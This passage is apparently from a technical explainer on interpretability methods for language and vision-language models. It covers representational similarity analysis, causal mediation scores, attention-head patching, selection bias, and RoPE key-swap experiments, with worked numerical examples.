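3. Build a target matrix from the coordinates of the missing objects. With $D$ for the distance between two of them, the entry for runs $t_1$ and $t_2$ is $1 - D(t_1,t_2)/\max D$, so it is 1 for the same place and 0 for the two places farthest apart.
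4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two matrices, and repeat for the other layers.

A second target matrix describes the objects' features. Its entry for a pair of missing objects is 1 if they share both colour and shape, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither.

Suppose the missing object is a red square at the top left in run 1, a red circle at the top right in run 2 and a blue square at the bottom right in run 3. The last column gives invented similarities for one layer.

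| Pair of runs | Position target | Feature target | Similarity in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.76 |

The model's similarities correlate at 0.98 with the position target and −0.33 with the feature target, so this layer groups the runs by position. The comparison works only if position and features vary independently, so Assouel and colleagues made each object the missing one in each cell equally often. One of their image sets has six objects, six cells and 200 runs for each combination, or 7,200 runs in total.

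In Qwen2-VL, the location of an object already described in the caption was clearest at that object's caption tokens in layers 14 to 17. At the final token, the location of the missing object was clearest in layers 18 to 21, and its colour and shape were clearest in layers 23 to 26. This order suggests that the model first determines the missing object's location and then uses it to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

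RSA compares whole vectors, so it can miss a positional feature that occupies only a few of their dimensions. Like a probe, it also can't show that the model uses the information RSA detects. In *From Correlation to Cause*, for example, Munigety (2026) disabled fifteen internal features of GPT-2 Small that each responded strongly to one particular name, and the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects.

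### The causal mediation score

To test for use, Assouel and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved towards a predicted answer. Let $c$ be the recipient run without the patch, $c^*$ the same run with the patch, $a$ the original answer and $a^*$ the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If $M(c)[a]$ is the logit of $a$ in run $c$, the causal mediation score is

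$$s = \left(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\right) - \left(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\right).$$

Suppose that the logits of $a$ and $a^*$ are 12 and 9 before the patch, and 10 and 10.5 after it. The predicted answer, $a^*$, was 3 behind and is now 0.5 ahead, so $s = 0.5 - (-3) = 3.5$. If the patch had instead given logits of 11 and 10, the score would be 2, but $a$ would still have the higher logit. A positive score therefore means that the patch shifted the logits toward the predicted answer, but the shift may not be enough to change the model's output.

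The score is in logits and has no fixed maximum, unlike the rescaled logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend. It can rank one model's heads within one experiment, but a score of 1 may be a large effect in one model and a small effect in another.

### Three sets of heads

The search used images of two objects. In Assouel and colleagues' example, the recipient image contains an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the caption reads "There is an orange triangle and a", and the correct next word is "purple". They ran three patching conditions, each aimed at a different set of heads and averaged over 50 samples.

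| Heads sought | How the donor image differs | Where the patch goes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval heads | The triangles have swapped places | Tokens describing the orange triangle | "orange" |
| ID selection heads | The triangles have swapped places | Final token | "orange" |
| Feature retrieval heads | The purple triangle is pink | Final token | "pink" |

ID retrieval heads look up the place of an object that the caption has already described. If a patch makes the model locate the orange triangle at the purple one's place, the model should treat that place as already described, move on to the other place and find the orange triangle there. ID selection heads select the place to describe next, so patching them should direct the model straight to the orange triangle. Feature retrieval heads read the colour and shape at the selected place, so patching in their output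 should also transfer the donor's colour.

When the triangles swap places, the donor's correct answer is still "purple". A patch that only copied that answer would leave the output unchanged, so a shift towards "orange" must come from something that differs between the two layouts. This separates the effects of position and content, which are confounded in simpler donor pairs.

In Qwen2-VL, the ID retrieval heads were mainly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. These ranges agree well with the RSA results. The 2025 version of the paper found only two sets of heads because it patched only the final token, whereas ID retrieval takes place earlier in the prompt. In that version, the five highest-scoring selection heads attended mainly to the words for the previously described object, and the five highest-scoring feature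 retrieval heads attended to the image patches of the object to be described. Both patterns fit the heads' proposed roles.

Scores differ greatly between the sets of heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the highest scores were about 0.16 for ID retrieval, 1.2 for ID selection and 3.5 for feature retrieval. Ranking all heads in a single list would therefore pick mostly feature retrieval heads. These are the wrong place to repair a positional signal because they act after the model has selected a location. Assouel and colleagues patched the ID selection heads to repair binding errors.

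They then tested whether the same heads matter in realistic pictures. They rendered 200 images, each with two coloured animals against a background such as a beach or a museum, and tried to make the model name the colour of the other animal. For each head $h$ in a set, they changed the output $o_h$ to

$$\tilde{o}_h = o_h + \alpha\,(d_t - d_o),$$

where $d_o$ and $d_t$ are the head's average outputs for the original and the intended place (left or right), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For the feature retrieval heads they edited the queries instead, since these heads should use the position ID to decide where to look. At the best settings, the edit succeeded more than 79 per cent of the time for all three sets in all seven models. The averages cover different animals and colours, so they carry little information about any particular animal, and the edit probably works through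 position.

A list of heads from one task may not suit another. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study that ranked heads by their share of the patching effect, compared localising an object with classifying it. The two tasks shared only two of their ten highest-ranked heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Larger sets seem to carry over better. Assouel and colleagues scored the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on captions and then disabled them during a counting task. Accuracy fell to zero once they disabled the top 250 of the model's 2,560 heads, but stayed close to 70 per cent after they disabled the bottom 500. Disabling 250 heads could damage many abilities besides counting, so the result doesn't identify which of those heads a positional patch should target.

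### Relative and absolute position IDs

A position ID could record an object's place in the whole picture or its place among the other objects. Moving a group of four shapes from the top left of a picture to the bottom right changes each shape's place in the picture but not its place in the group. An experimenter needs to know which kind of place the model encodes, because a prototype for "bottom right" is useless if it is based on the other kind.

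Assouel and colleagues tested this by placing two-by-two groups of shapes in a three-by-three grid. A group could be in any of four positions, all of which put one of its shapes in the centre cell. That shape's absolute place was always the same, but its relative place changed with the group's position, such as from bottom-right to top-left. They then ran RSA at the final token with one target matrix for absolute place and another for relative place. The Qwen models clearly matched relative place better. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models, which Assouel and colleagues suggest may be due to LLaVA's position embeddings or its smaller training set.

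A patching experiment gave similar results. In the donor, the shape missing from the caption was in the centre cell, which was the bottom-right corner of its group. The recipient had its group elsewhere, and its caption left out two shapes, one in the centre cell and one in the bottom-right corner of the new group. After receiving the outputs of the donor's ID selection heads, the model should describe the centre shape if its position IDs are absolute and the corner shape if they are relative. The preference for relative position was again clearer in Qwen than in LLaVA, so the paper's conclusion that position IDs are relative is better supported for Qwen.

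When the shapes fill the whole grid in both donor and recipient, relative and absolute place are the same, so the distinction doesn't affect the patch. It matters when the number or arrangement of objects varies. In Qwen models, each prototype should then be an average over runs in which the object has the same place in the group.

### Narrowing down the tokens and layers

A head can help at one token and do nothing, or even do harm, at another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) illustrate how adding up a component's scores across tokens can hide such differences. A connection that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another totals 0 and looks irrelevant. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object, ranking the connections between components with and without letting positive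 and negative scores cancel across tokens. The top 1 per cent of the two rankings differed by 17.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when they used a single method on different subsets of the data.

One way to avoid cancellation is to score whole layers at each token before looking at individual heads. Assouel and colleagues built on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied text models. That study scored each combination of layer and token, then scored single heads at the tokens relevant to its hypothesis. Some of those heads acted at the last item of each worked example in the prompt, and others at the final token.

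On a map of the residual stream at the final token, the highest scores can mislead because the last layers already contain the answer. The layer where the effect rises most steeply is more informative. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used this criterion in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* to study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the largest number in a list. They patched the final token in layers 18 to 22 and found the sharpest rise at layer 20, where the recovered share of the logit difference went from 0.09 to 0.55.

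These searches mostly use runs that the model gets right, so the sites they find may not be where failed runs go wrong. *Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) examined both correct and failed runs. In its videos, four animals in the four quarters of the screen each say the name of a country, and the model has to complete sentences such as "Japan is said by the". Jung, Jang and Chung applied RSA and the causal mediation score to four audio-visual models, patching the attention outputs of a quarter of the layers at a time. At the word "Japan", the models represented when the country's name was spoken, and at the final token they represented where the speaker was on the screen.

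The models did poorly on the bare question, so Jung and colleagues obtained correct runs by listing the other three speakers in the prompt. The internal vectors with and without this help differed most at the stage where the model converts the time of speaking into a place on the screen, and patching correct IDs there improved accuracy. This makes the conversion a good candidate for the source of the errors. However, naming three of the four animals also lets the model answer by elimination, which may explain some of the difference.

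### Scoring a chosen site on fresh trials

The best of many measurements tends to look better than it is. Suppose that none of the 784 heads in a model has any effect, and that each head's score varies across samples with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. Each head's average over 50 samples then has a standard error of about 0.1, and the highest of the 784 averages will be about 0.3 by chance. An experimenter who reports only that score will make the "best head" appear to have an effect.

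Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data to characterise the variables of interest and then to draw statistical inferences about them. The remedy, which Ravulapalli and colleagues used for their probes, is to choose the site on one set of trials and measure its effect on another.

As a group, the heads that Assouel and colleagues found are unlikely to be due to chance, although the highest ID retrieval scores in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were only about 0.2. In Qwen2-VL the high-scoring heads lay near the layers that RSA had picked out, and edits to the top-ranked heads worked on photorealistic images in every model. The success rates for those edits have a separate selection bias, because the researchers tried many values of the strength $\alpha$ and many numbers of heads, reported the best combination,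 and don't describe using separate images to choose it. With 200 images and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the best of 100 equally good and independent settings would overstate the rate by about 7 percentage points. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real bias is probably smaller. It could raise a success rate from 75 to 79 per cent, but it couldn't account for the effect itself.

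In their experiment on ordinary photographs, they separated some of the steps by estimating a position ID on one set of images and testing it on another, with three random splits.

A stricter design uses three sets of prompts. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy names, the researchers chose the heads on one set, computed the replacement vectors on a second and measured the effect on a third. The second and third sets shared no names or sentence templates. A head qualified only if replacing it increased both the correct name's probability and that name's lead over its competitors. This criterion avoids an arbitrary threshold for effect size.

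Separate trials matter even more when the experimenter fits a direction in the residual stream instead of picking from a list of heads, because there are far more directions to choose from. Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction to 16 examples, and patching along it produced the predicted answer on all 16 but on only 68.8 per cent of new examples. They therefore used 128 examples for fitting and 400 others for evaluation.

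### Patching a head together with its residual input

A head with a low score may still be essential. Hindupur and colleagues, working with lists of three numbers, looked for the heads in layer 14 that bring information about earlier numbers to a later one. They report that writing a single head into the recipient's residual stream "has almost no effect", so they patched each head together with the donor's layer 13 residual stream at the same token. Individual heads then had effects, and the later analysis of three-number lists relied on two of them, heads 14 and 18.

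The likely reason is that later layers combine what the head adds with what is already in the stream. If the stream still carries the recipient's version of the other information, the donor's output from one head doesn't fit it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for this dependence. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output measure when both the head and everything that bypasses it have their values from the good run, $Y_{00}$ when both have their values from the bad run, and $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ when only the head or only the bypass comes from the good run. The interaction is

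$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

Suppose the measure is 0 with no patch, 0.02 with the head patched alone, 0.20 with the residual stream patched alone and 0.60 with both. The interaction between the two patches is then 0.60 − 0.02 − 0.20 + 0 = 0.38. A joint patch needs the residual patch alone as its baseline, because without it an experimenter might credit the head with all of the 0.60, when the head accounts for at most 0.40. Hindupur and colleagues plotted this baseline next to their results.

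The interaction also makes the ranking of heads depend on the direction of the patch. Putting one head's good output into a bad run measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, and putting its bad output into a good run measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$. The two differ by exactly INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rankings over all the heads of a model. It was 0.996 when the donor and recipient prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task of naming who receives an object, the correlation for GPT-2 Small was 0.919 when the prompts differed only by swapped names and 0.509 when they differed more. For the larger GPT-2 Medium, it was as low as 0.15. Closely matched pairs therefore make single-head scores more trustworthy. A repair experiment patches good outputs into bad runs, so the ranking from that direction is the relevant one.

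Adding the scores of single heads also doesn't give the effect of patching those heads together. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads that researchers had identified as carrying out the naming task lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. An experimenter who plans to patch the top 20 heads should measure the effect of patching all 20 together.

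Patching a single head is sometimes enough. When Munigety patched head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small on the same task, it recovered 1.02 times the logit difference between the good and the bad run, while head 7 of layer 10 had a strongly negative recovery. Head 9 copies the name that the model is about to output, so later layers hardly need to combine its output with anything. Heads that supply a position for later heads to use act further from the output, so single-head patches are more likely to underestimate their effect.

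### Logit difference, probability and accuracy

The choice of measure also affects which heads an experimenter finds. Probability takes every next token into account, but it compresses changes near zero. Suppose that the correct answer has a probability of 0.02 in the recipient run. A patch that raises its logit by 4, leaving the other logits as they were, brings the probability to about 0.53. A patch that lowers the logit by 4 reduces the probability by only 0.02, although the logit changes by the same amount. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can therefore overlook components that hurt performance. The logit difference treats increases and decreases alike.

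The logit difference also has a weakness, because it compares only two tokens. If a patch damages the model so badly that a full stop gets the highest score, the logit difference between "orange" and "purple" may still change as predicted. The GateGap metric of Karim and colleagues would detect the damage.

Accuracy, the share of runs in which the model gives the predicted answer, is the measure closest to the goal of a repair. It is a poor guide during the search, though, because most single heads are too weak to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues found that accuracy gave too little signal for lists of three numbers, so they switched to a normalised logit difference. Haklay and colleagues reported both kinds of measure when they checked whether a selected part of the model behaves like the whole. They consider agreement on the output token better grounded in behaviour than agreement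 on a score.

Accuracy also depends on how much of the answer the experimenter checks. In one of Hindupur and colleagues' patches, the donor prompt compared 55 with 70 and the recipient prompt compared 55 with 33. The donor's larger number came second, so a patch that transfers only the position of the larger number should change the recipient's answer to "33". When they copied the whole residual stream at the second number from layer 13, the model answered "30", which joins the first digit of 33 to the last digit of the donor's 70. This patch produced the right first digit in 98 per cent of their test pairs, but the right whole number in only 11.5 per cent. A patch along a single direction produced the right first digit in 79 per cent and the right whole number in 78.5 per cent.

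The whole-vector patch had carried over some of the donor's content along with the position, and a score based on the first token hid this. The same could happen with captions, because Assouel and colleagues compute their causal mediation scores from the colour word alone. A patch that produced the right colour but the wrong shape would score as well as one that moved the model to the right object. Logit difference is therefore suitable for ranking candidate sites, but the final test of a site should use the complete answer, such as "orange triangle".

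## Editing attention keys

If a model attends to the wrong position because a key contains the wrong positional feature, correcting the key should correct the attention. But keys also contain content, such as a name or a colour, and many models rotate keys before using them, so two experiments that both swap keys can test different things.

### What changes and what stays the same

Adding a vector $\delta$ to the key of token $i$ changes the score that a token $t$ gives it by $q_t \cdot \delta/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $q_t$ is the query of token $t$. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the edit multiplies the weight on token $i$, relative to every unedited token, by

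$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Raising the score by 1 multiplies the relative weight by about 2.7. The effect depends on the query, and a head's attention does not change if its query is perpendicular to $\delta$.

Editing the key at token $i$ doesn't change the value there, so in the edited layer other tokens receive the same content from it but in a different amount. The values in later layers do change, because the new attention weights alter the head's output and therefore the residual stream, from which those layers compute their keys and values. To hold the values fixed throughout, an experimenter has to record them in an unedited run and write them back in every later layer.

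*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested keys and values separately on long documents containing a hidden fact. When the distant text had real keys but synthesised values, 70 to 99 per cent of the attention on that text still went to the right passage, but the model retrieved the fact in none of 16 trials. The model also failed every time when the keys were synthesised, so retrieval needs both real keys and real values.

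Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, swapped keys, values or both between pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. Swapping the values tended to make the models answer as if they had received the other prompt. Under the study's hypothesis, recall should fail when the keys are swapped, because the content is still there but the queries no longer match the keys. A drop in accuracy after a key edit may therefore mean only that the new key doesn't match the queries.

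Researchers can also edit keys in only some heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In selected heads, they removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key at "Sally", without changing the values. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead.

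They had to edit between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads to get this effect. They suspect that when the edited heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to. In support of this, freezing the attention of all the other heads more than halved the number they had to edit. Editing only one or two heads may therefore have no effect, even if the model normally relies on those heads.

### How RoPE puts position into a key

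RoPE divides a query or key with $d$ coordinates into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position:

$$x^{(j)} \;\longmapsto\; R(m\,\omega_j)\,x^{(j)}, \qquad R(\phi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $x^{(j)}$ is pair $j$ of a query or key at position $m$, and $\omega_j$ is the angle by which that pair turns per position. Rotating two vectors by the same amount doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference between the two rotations matters. As *LoopGuard* (2026) shows, the attention score between tokens $t$ and $i$ therefore depends on their positions only through the distance between them. In terms of the query $q_t$ and the key $k_i$ before rotation, the score is

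$$s_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{j}\left(q_t^{(j)}\right)^{\top} R\big(\omega_j(i-t)\big)\,k_i^{(j)}.$$

The pairs rotate at different speeds. *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026) gives the standard formula, $\omega_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$, with $j$ counting from 0. If $d$ is 128, the first pair turns by 57.3° per token and the last by less than 0.01°. Moving a key by two tokens therefore turns its first pair by 115° but barely turns its last pair.

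RoPE doesn't rotate values. It affects where a head looks, but not directly what the head reads there.

### Three ways to exchange two keys

Suppose a head has only one pair of coordinates, all vectors have length 1, and RoPE rotates them by 20° per position. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is the cosine of the angle between the rotated query and the rotated key. The query is at position 10 and starts at 0°, so RoPE rotates it to 200°. Key A is at position 8 and also starts at 0°, so it rotates to 160°. Key B is at position 9 and starts at 53.13°, so it rotates to 233.13°. The query is 40° from key A and 33.13° from key B, so the scores are 0.766 and 0.837.

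An experimenter can exchange the two keys in three ways:

- **Rotated-key swap.** Exchange the keys after RoPE has rotated them. Each key keeps the angle of its old position.
- **Unrotated-key swap.** Exchange the keys before RoPE rotates them. Each key gets the rotation for its new position.
- **Angle swap.** Leave the keys where they are, but rotate A as if it were at position 9 and B as if it were at position 8.

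| Edit | In slot A | In slot B | Score at slot A | Score at slot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Key A, rotated for 8 | Key B, rotated for 9 | 0.766 | 0.837 |
| Rotated-key swap | Key B, rotated for 9 | Key A, rotated for 8 | 0.837 | 0.766 |
| Unrotated-key swap | Key B, rotated for 8 | Key A, rotated for 9 | 0.974 | 0.940 |
| Angle swap | Key A, rotated for 9 | Key B, rotated for 8 | 0.940 | 0.974 |

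In the unrotated-key swap, for example, key B's angle becomes 53.13° + 160° = 213.13°. This is 13.13° from the query, and the cosine of 13.13° is 0.974.

The rotated-key swap exchanges the two scores exactly. For any query that comes after both tokens, the softmax denominator doesn't change, so every other token keeps the same weight. The other two edits raise both scores, so the two slots together draw attention away from the rest of the text. The output may then change because the model has lost information from a third token.

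Without an edit, slot B has the higher score. The rotated-key swap and the unrotated-key swap both put slot A ahead, but the angle swap does not. In this example, what the keys contained before rotation is enough to reverse the order. Using only the rotated-key swap as a test of position would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

An unrotated key can still contain positional information. The model computes the key from the residual stream, which may carry an item's rank in a list, an object's place in an image or a token index that earlier layers inferred from the causal mask. The angle swap tests only the token index that RoPE supplies, while the unrotated-key swap moves every other positional feature in the key, along with names, colours and everything else it contains.

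### Changing only the angle or only the content

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens because RoPE gives the first token's key a distinctive angle. In 100 text sequences of 64 tokens, they changed only that angle, rotating the key as if the token were at a random later position.

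This made little difference. The share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3 fell from 93.1 to 92.7 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 81.7 to 79.3 per cent in Qwen2-7B. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 3.4 to 15.3 per cent.

Kiya and colleagues then tested another source of positional information, the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, the share of heads in Llama-2-7B that focused on that token rose from 0.7 to 84 per cent. The first token's position therefore matters, but the model seems to get it mainly from the mask. If swapping angles has no effect, that is evidence against RoPE as the source of the positional information, but not against a positional explanation in general. Kiya and colleagues also note that they changed only the key's angle, so they can't rule out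 effects that involve the query's angle.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) made the opposite edit, in a head that attends to the opening bracket matching a later closing bracket. The experimenters replaced the key at the opening bracket with the key from the same position in another sequence, which had a different type of opening bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063.

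Taking the donor key from the same token position keeps the rotation angle fixed, so copying the key before or after RoPE gives the same result. The keys' contents can still include positional features, though. For instance, the two brackets may differ in nesting depth, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of bracket type.

That head is also unusual in that RoPE rotates only 64 of its 256 coordinates. The study recomputed attention from the rotated and unrotated coordinates separately. The matching bracket received the most attention in 17.6 per cent of cases with all 256 coordinates, 15.3 per cent with only those that RoPE doesn't rotate, and 0.04 per cent with only those it does. An experimenter can make this comparison before editing anything, to estimate how much effect to expect from an angle swap.

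### Moving a position ID with a difference vector

Testing whether vision language models use position IDs requires exchanging the IDs of two objects while leaving their colours and shapes in place. Neither an unrotated-key swap nor an angle swap does this. Assouel and colleagues instead estimated how a key differs, on average, when an object is in one place rather than another.

They used images of four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own shape and colour, and asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of a named shape. Let $x_A^l$ be the average key in layer $l$ over the four image patches at place A, and $x_B^l$ the same average at place B. The difference vector is

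$$D^l_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[x_B^l - x_A^l\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many images. They then changed the keys of the two objects in a given image to

$$K^l_{A'} = K^l_A + D^l_{A\to B}, \qquad K^l_{B'} = K^l_B - D^l_{A\to B}.$$

The averaging is meant to remove the content. Suppose a key is the sum of a content part and a positional part, so that a square at A has the key $c_{\text{square}} + p_A$ and a circle at B has $c_{\text{circle}} + p_B$. If every shape and colour appears equally often in both places, the content parts cancel in the average and $D^l_{A\to B}$ equals $p_B - p_A$. Adding it to the square's key gives $c_{\text{square}} + p_B$, which keeps the square's content but has B's position ID.

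This assumes that position and content are roughly additive in the keys. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) makes the same assumption for GPT-2 Small. The unnormalised attention weight is then the product of a positional factor and a content factor, because $\exp(a+b) = \exp(a)\exp(b)$, so a difference vector changes only the positional factor.

Suppose the question is about the colour of the shape at A. A head could search for the position ID of A or directly for the shape. This edit can distinguish the two kinds of head, whereas swapping whole keys cannot. The table shows which object's colour each kind would read.

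| Edit to the keys of A and B | Head that searches by position ID | Head that searches by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole keys | Colour of B | Colour of B |
| Exchange only the position IDs | Colour of B | Colour of A |

A successful swap of whole keys would be consistent with either mechanism. But if adding a difference vector makes the model output B's colour, the head must have used information that varies with position.

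Assouel and colleagues first made this edit in layers 21 to 28, where they had found the feature retrieval heads. The edit made the model answer with the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of places.

The later version of the paper extended the experiment to six models, four from the Qwen family and two from the LLaVA family. Assouel and colleagues now calculated an average key $d^l_i$ for each position ID $i$ and added a strength $\alpha$. For an object $o_0$ with ID 0 and an object $o_1$ with ID 1, the edited keys are

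$$\tilde K^{o_0}_l = K^{o_0}_l + \alpha\left(d^l_1 - d^l_0\right), \qquad \tilde K^{o_1}_l = K^{o_1}_l + \alpha\left(d^l_0 - d^l_1\right).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 2 and edited the layers that contain the 20 highest-scoring feature retrieval heads. They report that the edit was highly effective in all six models.

The edit's strength, $\alpha$, makes the result a little harder to interpret, because a head may respond more reliably to an exaggerated signal than to an ordinary one. With $\alpha = 1$, the square's key in the example would become $c_{\text{square}} + p_B$, as it should in a plain exchange. With $\alpha = 2$, it becomes $c_{\text{square}} + 2p_B - p_A$, which overshoots the other object's position ID by the full difference between the two IDs. The 2025 version had no multiplier and still succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time, so the exaggeration isn't necessary in Qwen2-VL.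 For the other five models, the result shows that the direction matters, but not that a position ID of normal size would be enough.

In the later version, the edit comes before RoPE. The order matters because keys at two places differ after rotation even if their contents are identical. If $\bar c$ is the average content of a key and $i_A$ and $i_B$ are the token positions of two patches, then the average difference between their rotated keys contains the term

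$$\left(R(\omega i_B) - R(\omega i_A)\right)\bar c$$

for each pair of coordinates. A difference vector calculated after rotation would therefore mix the position ID with the token index.

Both versions of the experiment used images in which every object was easy to identify, so they don't test whether faulty IDs cause errors.

### Why editing more layers can work worse

Assouel and colleagues found that applying the difference vectors only in layers 21 to 28 of Qwen2-VL was far more effective than applying them in all layers or only in the layers before 21. They don't explain why editing the additional layers weakens the effect.

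Swapping positional information in both the keys and the values could cancel out. To answer a question about the square, the model first has to find the square's position ID, which it seems to do in earlier layers by reading the values of the image patches. Assouel and colleagues swapped the positional part of those values in layers 5 to 15, and this also had a significant effect on the colour the model reported. If an experimenter made both edits, the question about the square would retrieve the circle's position ID. In the later layers, the key edit would have attached that ID to the square's patches, so the model would return to the square and give the original answer.

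The same cancellation could happen when only the keys are edited, if editing them in the early layers also made the model retrieve the wrong ID. But then editing only the early layers should have changed the answer, and it mostly didn't, so cancellation probably explains only part of the result.

Another possible reason is that the early edits damage the computation. Image patches attend to other patches, so editing their keys in layer 5 changes the information they collect from one another, and therefore their keys and values in layer 21. The difference vector for layer 21 comes from runs without earlier edits and may no longer fit these changed keys. Difference vectors may also represent different things in different layers. In the early layers, the average difference between keys at two places may reflect whatever patches use to find their neighbours, and changing it could disrupt the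 grouping of patches into objects.

The wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the exchanges cancel, the model should give the original colour. If the edits do damage, it should sometimes give the colour of a third object or no colour at all. An experimenter can also start with the layers that contain the relevant heads and add earlier layers one at a time, recording all types of answer at each step.

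If an experiment edits the keys in too few layers, a later, unedited layer may retrieve the original information again, as Kamath and colleagues suspect happened with "Aunt Sally". Some experiments therefore edit the keys in a chosen layer and every layer after it.

### A swap of rotated keys in Llama 3.1-8B

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, used this design to study how a language model continues a series of numbers in which the differences repeat but the numbers never do. One series contains 411, 417 and 409, so a difference of +6 is followed by one of −8. Much later, the series ends with 444 and 450, another difference of +6. The next difference should therefore be −8, which makes the correct answer 442.

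Earlier experiments in the study had located the important information at two tokens. Token 27 (the number 409 in the example) carries the difference the model has to add, and token 25 (the number 417) carries the previous difference. Chowdhury and colleagues exchanged the keys of these two tokens in a chosen layer and all later layers, and restored the original value vectors. If the final token finds the difference by its key, it should now attend to token 25 instead of token 27 and read token 25's value. The model would then add +6 instead of −8 and answer 456.

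Chowdhury and colleagues ran the test on 100 series that the model had continued correctly. The probability of the alternative answer rose and that of the correct answer fell, but the correct answer was still more likely. They conclude that positional cues contribute to retrieval but can't override the information in the values. They think the value at token 27 must itself encode that its difference follows the one the model processed last.

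Other explanations are also possible. The comma after 409 may also have collected the difference of −8, and since its key was unchanged, heads could still read the difference from there. Attention may also have been divided between tokens 25 and 27 before the swap, in which case swapping their keys would move only part of the weight. Measuring the attention on each of these tokens after the swap would show how much moved.

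A more basic problem with treating the result as evidence about position is that the swap changed more than position. Chowdhury and colleagues define their keys as the vectors after RoPE, so they made a rotated-key swap, which exchanged the angles for positions 25 and 27 together with everything else in the two keys. The key at token 27 may encode that the preceding difference was +6, and a head could find the token by matching this with the last difference in the series. The swap would redirect that head even if RoPE played no role.

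The differences in every series also start repeating at the same point, so the difference the model needs is always at token 27, 31 tokens before the final comma. A head could find it by this distance or by the difference that precedes it, and both methods always lead to the same token.

Repeating the experiment with an unrotated-key swap and an angle swap would make the result easier to interpret. If the head relies on distance, the angle swap should move probability towards 456 and the unrotated-key swap should have little effect. If the head matches the preceding difference, these effects should be reversed. Varying the length of the repeating pattern would also test this, because the distance to the correct token would then differ between series.

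Even with these additions, the experiment wouldn't test what causes errors, because the model had already solved all 100 series.

### Patching keys and values along one route

Editing a key normally affects every later token that attends to it. An experimenter can narrow the edit further by using the new key only when certain tokens attend to that position. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) did this with keys and values together in small transformers they trained on arithmetic.

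Each problem gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and asks for the digit at position $D$ when $N$ is written in base $B$. For example, 255 in base 16 has two digits, both with the value 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$. For $D = 2$ the answer is 0, because there is no third digit. Three ten-layer models, trained from different starting points, solved an average of 99.8 per cent of new problems.

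Probes suggested that the token for $D$ held more than the digit position. From its residual stream, Darade and Thorat could decode $N/B^D$, a quantity that would be useful for calculating the answer, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect). To find out whether the model used this quantity, they patched the connection from this token to the output tokens:

1. Run the donor problem and the recipient problem separately.
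2. Run the recipient again and, in the chosen layer, calculate a key and a value for the $D$ token from the donor's residual stream.
3. Use this key and value only when an output token attends to the $D$ token. All other tokens still get the recipient's key and value, and the residual stream at the $D$ token doesn't change.

Every donor differed from the recipient in only one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

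| Donor differs in | Layers patched | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | Layer 1 only | 25.1% | 67.6% |
| $D$ | All | 0% | 99.8% |
| $N$ | All | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | All | 100% | 0% |

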